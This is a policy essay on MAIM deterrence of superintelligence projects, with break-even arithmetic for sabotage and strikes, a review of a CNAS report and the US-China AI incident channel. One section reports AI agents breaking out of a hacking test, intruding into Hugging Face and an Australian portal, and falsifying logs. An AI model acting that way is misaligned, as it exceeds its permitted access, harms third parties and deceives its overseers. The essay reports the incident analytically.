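5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The paper recommends that governments keep this stable by explaining in advance which conduct would provoke which response. It also recommends that they build large data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people.

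*Superintelligence Strategy* presents MAIM (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction) both as a description of the current situation and as a recommendation. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* separates the two, which is useful because the evidence for the description is thin. American and Chinese companies regularly announce bigger models and data centres, but no government has publicly threatened to sabotage a rival's project in response, and nobody has documented a state sabotaging a training run. A defender of MAIM can answer that no project has yet come close enough to superintelligence to provoke a rival. That may be true, but it would make MAIM a forecast of how states will behave, not a description of how they behave now.

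### When an attack would pay

A government considering an attack has to compare the danger it would remove with the cost of attacking. In the simplest form, an attack pays when

p × q × L > C

Here p is the chance that the rival's project makes it dominant, q is the share of that risk that sabotage removes, L is the loss if the rival becomes dominant, and C is what the attacker loses by attacking, including through retaliation.

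Suppose L is 100 in arbitrary units, sabotage removes half the risk (q = 0.5), and the attacker loses 8 by carrying it out (C = 8). If p is 0.2, the attack removes an expected loss of 10 and is worthwhile, but if p is 0.1, it removes only 5 and is not. The break-even value of p is C ÷ (q × L), which here is 0.16.

Suppose the project is American. Washington and Beijing agree on every number except the chance of dominance, which Washington puts at 10 percent and Beijing at 20 percent. Washington concludes that an attack would be irrational and treats Chinese threats as a bluff, while Beijing concludes that it should attack. Both governments are reasoning honestly, and nothing could settle the disagreement beforehand because nobody has ever seen a superintelligence.

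Specialists disagree in the same way. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that performs at a human level on a wide variety of tasks. It argues that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because the state would still have to turn it into wealth and military power at an acceptable cost, and might fail. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that even a much better hacker would be unlikely to leave an enemy defenceless. Russia has had strong reasons to use all its cyber weapons against Ukraine and has not disabled the country with them, and an AI has no reliable way into systems that are cut off from outside networks.

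Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) give a reason to choose a higher p in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that the decisive advantage would be the speed at which a superintelligence could produce one new weapon after another, rather than any single weapon. They also answer MAIM's main critics. Khoja works at Hendrycks's centre, which funds the magazine that published the essay.

The formula gives a different break-even point for each kind of attack. These values are invented, with L at 100 throughout:

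| Action | Share of risk removed (q) | Cost (C) | Pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly corrupting a training run | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Openly attacking power and cooling by computer | 0.2 | 3 | 0.15 |
| Bombing data centres | 0.5 | 8 | 0.16 |
| Bombing data centres, with a high risk of nuclear war | 0.5 | 40 | 0.80 |

Covert sabotage becomes worthwhile at a lower p than the other options because its cost is so low. But at p = 0.2, the lower-cost bombing option has the largest net gain, at 2, compared with 1 for the open cyberattack and 0.5 for the covert one. A government that followed the formula might therefore skip the milder steps. The formula also assumes that an attack can't make things worse. After Israel bombed Osirak, Iraq expanded a secret weapons programme, and in a case like that q could be negative.

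### Judging a rival's progress

A government can't know when to attack unless it knows how far its rival's AI project has got. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* calls the difficulty of observing this progress a critical vulnerability of MAIM. Outsiders can count data centres and chips, but those counts don't reveal better algorithms.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely. They reply that these dangers come with any race to superintelligence, and that MAIM would reduce them by encouraging inspections. They mention location checks for chips and AI-assisted inspections of data centres.

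The race does create the problem, but MAIM makes mistakes more dangerous because it requires governments to act on what they think they see. Suppose a state watches for a warning sign, such as leading researchers suddenly ceasing to publish. The sign appears in 80 percent of cases where a rival has begun a recursion and in 20 percent of cases where it hasn't. Before the sign appears, the state thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a recursion is under way. In 1,000 such situations, 50 would involve a real recursion, and the sign would appear in 40 of them. It would also appear in 190 of the other 950. Once the sign appears, the chance of a real recursion is therefore 40 in 230, or about 17 percent.

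If every recursion would lead to dominance, that probability is just above the break-even point of 0.16. Under the formula, an attack is therefore worthwhile even though it would be a mistake about five times in six. L is so large that attacking seems worthwhile even when the danger is small, so better information would help more than improving the threat.

Inspections could supply that information, but the governments threatening each other would have to agree to them. Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat would give them a reason to agree. The Cold War partly supports this view. The United States and the Soviet Union began limiting their missiles in 1972 and accepted regular inspections on each other's soil in a 1987 treaty. In between, each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite. Satellites can also find data centres, but they can't see what the chips inside are computing.

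### Where the line is

Deterrence usually requires the other side to know what it must not do. Critics say MAIM has no such red line. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the intelligence recursion is its red line, and that the line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, but they haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threat. Laws also use vague words such as "reasonable", and judges still apply them.

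The comparison with cyberattacks is not very close. A country can leave the American power grid alone without stopping anything it was already doing, whereas MAIM would require a rival to abandon research that its companies do every day. The strategist Thomas Schelling called the second kind of demand compellence and considered it harder than deterrence, partly because the other side has to give in visibly.

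It is also hard to tell when a recursion has started. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish fully autonomous AI research from research in which AI merely assists, but a company can hand over the work bit by bit, and there may be no particular day on which people stop mattering to the research. CNAS similarly argues that AGI's arrival might be neither sudden nor visible. Two governments could therefore sincerely disagree about whether one of them had crossed a line.

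According to Hendrycks and Khoja, another critic, David Abecassis, objects that a recursion could finish in days or weeks, before anyone could respond. They say most projections allow months to years, and that inspections would make it possible to agree on earlier lines with a wider margin. Months would be enough time for an air strike but might not be enough for covert sabotage, which took years to prepare at Natanz, unless the attacker had already got into the developer's network. A very fast recursion would therefore rule out milder responses such as covert sabotage before it ruled out an air strike.

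### Delay and hardening

Sabotage may only delay a project, and it may hit only one of several developers. If four developers were equally likely to succeed first, eliminating one would remove at most a quarter of the risk, and probably much less, because the others would continue their work.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues, as Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, add that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged. If so, it may as well carry on. Suppose dominance is worth 100 to the state that achieves it, p is still 0.2 and q is still 0.5. Even if rivals are certain to sabotage the project, its expected value is (1 − 0.5) × 0.2 × 100 = 10. To make the state stop, they would have to threaten it with more than 10 in further harm, which means threatening something besides the project.

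In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a rival. A determined rival would have to spend money protecting its project, which would slow it down. Small acts of sabotage would show how strongly other states objected, and a rival that ignored them would reveal its intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that MAIM only needs to work for some years, until states agree on something more reliable.

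A few years of delay could be valuable if governments used them well. But using sabotage to send a message conflicts with keeping it secret. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney criticised MAIM because victims may not be able to tell who attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the risk of sabotage can deter whether or not anyone can attribute it. That is true of the general risk, but a developer that blames a spoiled training run on its own engineers has received no message, and one that blames the wrong country may retaliate against it.

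Treating protection as a sign of aggression is also risky, because a developer needs strong security against criminals and spies whatever its government plans, and a rival can't easily tell from outside why a company has tightened security. Hendrycks and Khoja nonetheless want states to avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that others could see as a drastic escalation.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose nearly the opposite policy. They want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack. They draw on the Cold War, when both sides built forces that could ride out a first strike, so neither had much to gain by striking first. In the formula, resilience lowers q. If bombing data centres removed only 20 percent of the risk, the break-even p would rise from 0.16 to 0.40.

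Resilience has drawbacks that the formula doesn't show. A rival that expects to lose its chance to attack has a reason to do so before the protection is finished. Resilience also makes it harder to stop a project that really is about to produce something uncontrollable, which is the danger Hendrycks and his co-authors most want states to be able to prevent. The choice between the two policies depends on whether one fears a mistaken attack more than an unstoppable project. Since governments would judge each other's progress poorly, the case for resilience seems stronger for now, at least for measures such as backups and spare capacity, which developers need anyway.

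### Nuclear escalation

In a conflict between the United States and China, the total cost C has to include the chance of a nuclear war. If such a war would also cost 100, a total cost of 8 allows at most an 8 percent chance of war, and only if there is no other harm. If the chance of war were 40 percent, the attacker would have to be at least 80 percent sure that the rival's project would bring dominance.

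Hendrycks and Khoja do not separately address the nuclear danger. They reply generally that a race to superintelligence would invite conflict with or without MAIM, and that agreed steps would at least give each side some warning. They mention that a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leading models. They also regard a bid for dominance as a possible act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence.

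International law gives that last argument little support. Article 51 of the UN Charter allows self-defence if an armed attack occurs, and many governments would extend this to an attack that is about to happen, but a training run is neither. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that few people yet see building a superintelligence as a grave escalation, but expect opinion to change as its dangers become clearer.

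One precedent offered for MAIM is American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and the United States and Israel still had to attack again eight months later. The Soviet Union considered striking China's nuclear facilities when China already had the bomb, but held back.

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is a better precedent for MAIM. The United States threatened to attack Soviet missiles in Cuba, and the Soviet Union removed them, so a threat can work between nuclear powers. But Kennedy also promised in return not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. And the United States had photographed the missiles from the air and could later watch them leave. A government that demanded an end to an AI project would find it much harder to check that the project had ended.

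### What the Stokes report recommends

The CNAS report by Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, came out on 27 August 2026 and became famous for one of its options, bombing Chinese data centers. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* presented this as his recommendation. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) was closer to the report's text.

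The report makes nine recommendations, none of which calls for bombing. It recommends that the United States hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. It also recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China develops it first. The other recommendations are milder and include talks with China and better tracking of frontier models.

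Stokes declines to judge whether AGI will arrive. He imagines a world in which it is near or already exists so that he can examine the choices governments would face. Both articles also wrongly describe him as treating AGI as inevitable.

Stokes does discuss the strikes that the press reported. He considers what a "laggard state" could do about a rival that is ahead, from diplomacy and espionage to sabotage and missiles. He thinks a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He calls bombing the most dangerous option and the most likely to escalate, but he considers it even as a preventive step, before China has AGI. American agencies would first have to work out which sites to hit, what weapons to use, and how likely a general war would be. He thinks China's own record of theft would justify stealing its AGI, but notes that for decades American intelligence has not been organised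 to collect technological secrets.

Officials can plan for strikes without wanting them, and an exercise might well persuade them that strikes would fail. RAND has already run a related exercise four times, with players acting as the president's senior security advisers in a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which began with a massive cyberattack. But William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group in Washington, said that striking data centres for what they might do in future would be the height of recklessness.

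Beijing has to judge how far such a report reflects American policy. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, stressed how close CNAS is to the government. Kurt Campbell, who helped to found CNAS, later coordinated Asia policy at the White House. The editorial warned that extreme ideas could become official policy in the same way. That inference isn't absurd, since American think tanks do supply officials and ideas to new administrations, though the newspaper had an obvious interest in making Washington look reckless. MAIM relies on governments reading each other's signals correctly, but within about two weeks some of the American press had presented a think tank's list of options as a call for bombing, and the Chinese press had presented it as a hint of official thinking.

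### Intrusions and outages with no state behind them

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, intruders broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models. The company disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that the intruders were probably its own AI agents, which had broken out of a test of their hacking abilities. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, nearly 700 agents took part and falsified logs to hide their activity. METR, a research group that examined the incident, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

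To investigators, a large, coordinated intrusion with falsified logs looks like the work of an intelligence agency. If the agents had broken into a Chinese laboratory instead, Chinese investigators might have correctly traced them to an American company but wrongly concluded that the American government was responsible. Washington would have had to persuade Beijing that nobody had ordered hundreds of American hacking agents to attack a Chinese company.

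It could easily have happened. VOA reports that an OpenAI agent also got into an Australian government portal for health data. Australia, an American ally, had little reason to suspect an attack.

Ordinary breakdowns can cause the same confusion. On 18 November 2025, a failure at Cloudflare, a company that carries a large share of the web's traffic, cut off ChatGPT and many other services. Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected a huge attack, partly because the company's status page, which ran on separate equipment, happened to fail at the same time. The cause was a configuration file that had doubled in size after a database change. Outages in November 2026 again raised fears of an attack, until engineers traced them to technical faults.

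Cloudflare's engineers corrected their mistake within hours because they could examine their own systems. A foreign government that lost access to the same services would have had to rely on the company's explanation. The danger of mistaking a failure for an attack would be greater during a crisis, especially if a government had just threatened to attack the data centres that failed.

Suspicion can also be justified, since Iran did attack Amazon's data centres in the Gulf with drones. A drone strike leaves little doubt about what happened, whereas a hack and a software fault can look nearly identical for days.

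### The US–China incident channel

On 25 September 2026, after Trump and Xi met in Washington, the White House announced that the two countries would set up a "communication channel" for AI incidents. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that they also agreed on a Super Intelligence Dialogue about the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. The name reflects Trump's preference for "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence". The Greek technology site InfoCom notes that the announcement gave no starting date for the channel and did not say which incidents would count or what the two sides would tell each other.

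The specialists VOA interviewed suggested which AI incidents the two governments should tell each other about. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country, as happened at Hugging Face. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents from deliberate attacks, and said both leaders should hear quickly about anything affecting the control of nuclear weapons.

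Progress since then has been modest. On 10 November Scott Bessent told an audience in New York that the dialogue had begun. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from Russian state media, quotes him as expecting the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Two days later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the channel as still in development. At the start of December neither government had publicly reported using it.

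A working channel would be most useful in a case like Hugging Face. If Washington told Beijing, before the Chinese victim noticed, that an American company's agents had escaped, the warning would be fairly believable, because a government that had ordered the intrusion would have no reason to reveal it. An explanation given only after the victim had traced the attack would look like an excuse. How early Washington could warn Beijing depends on how quickly companies find and report their own accidents, and OpenAI took a week to identify its agents.

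The channel can do much less about deliberate sabotage. A state that had secretly corrupted a rival's training run could use it to deny having done so, and the 2015 pledge on commercial hacking showed how hard it is to tell whether such assurances are sincere. As the two governments have described it, the channel is also not a place to negotiate the red lines that MAIM requires. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

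The Cold War again provides a model. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. They could use the direct line between Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis. The United States and China have had such lines too, but China has not always answered. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, but Beijing declined.
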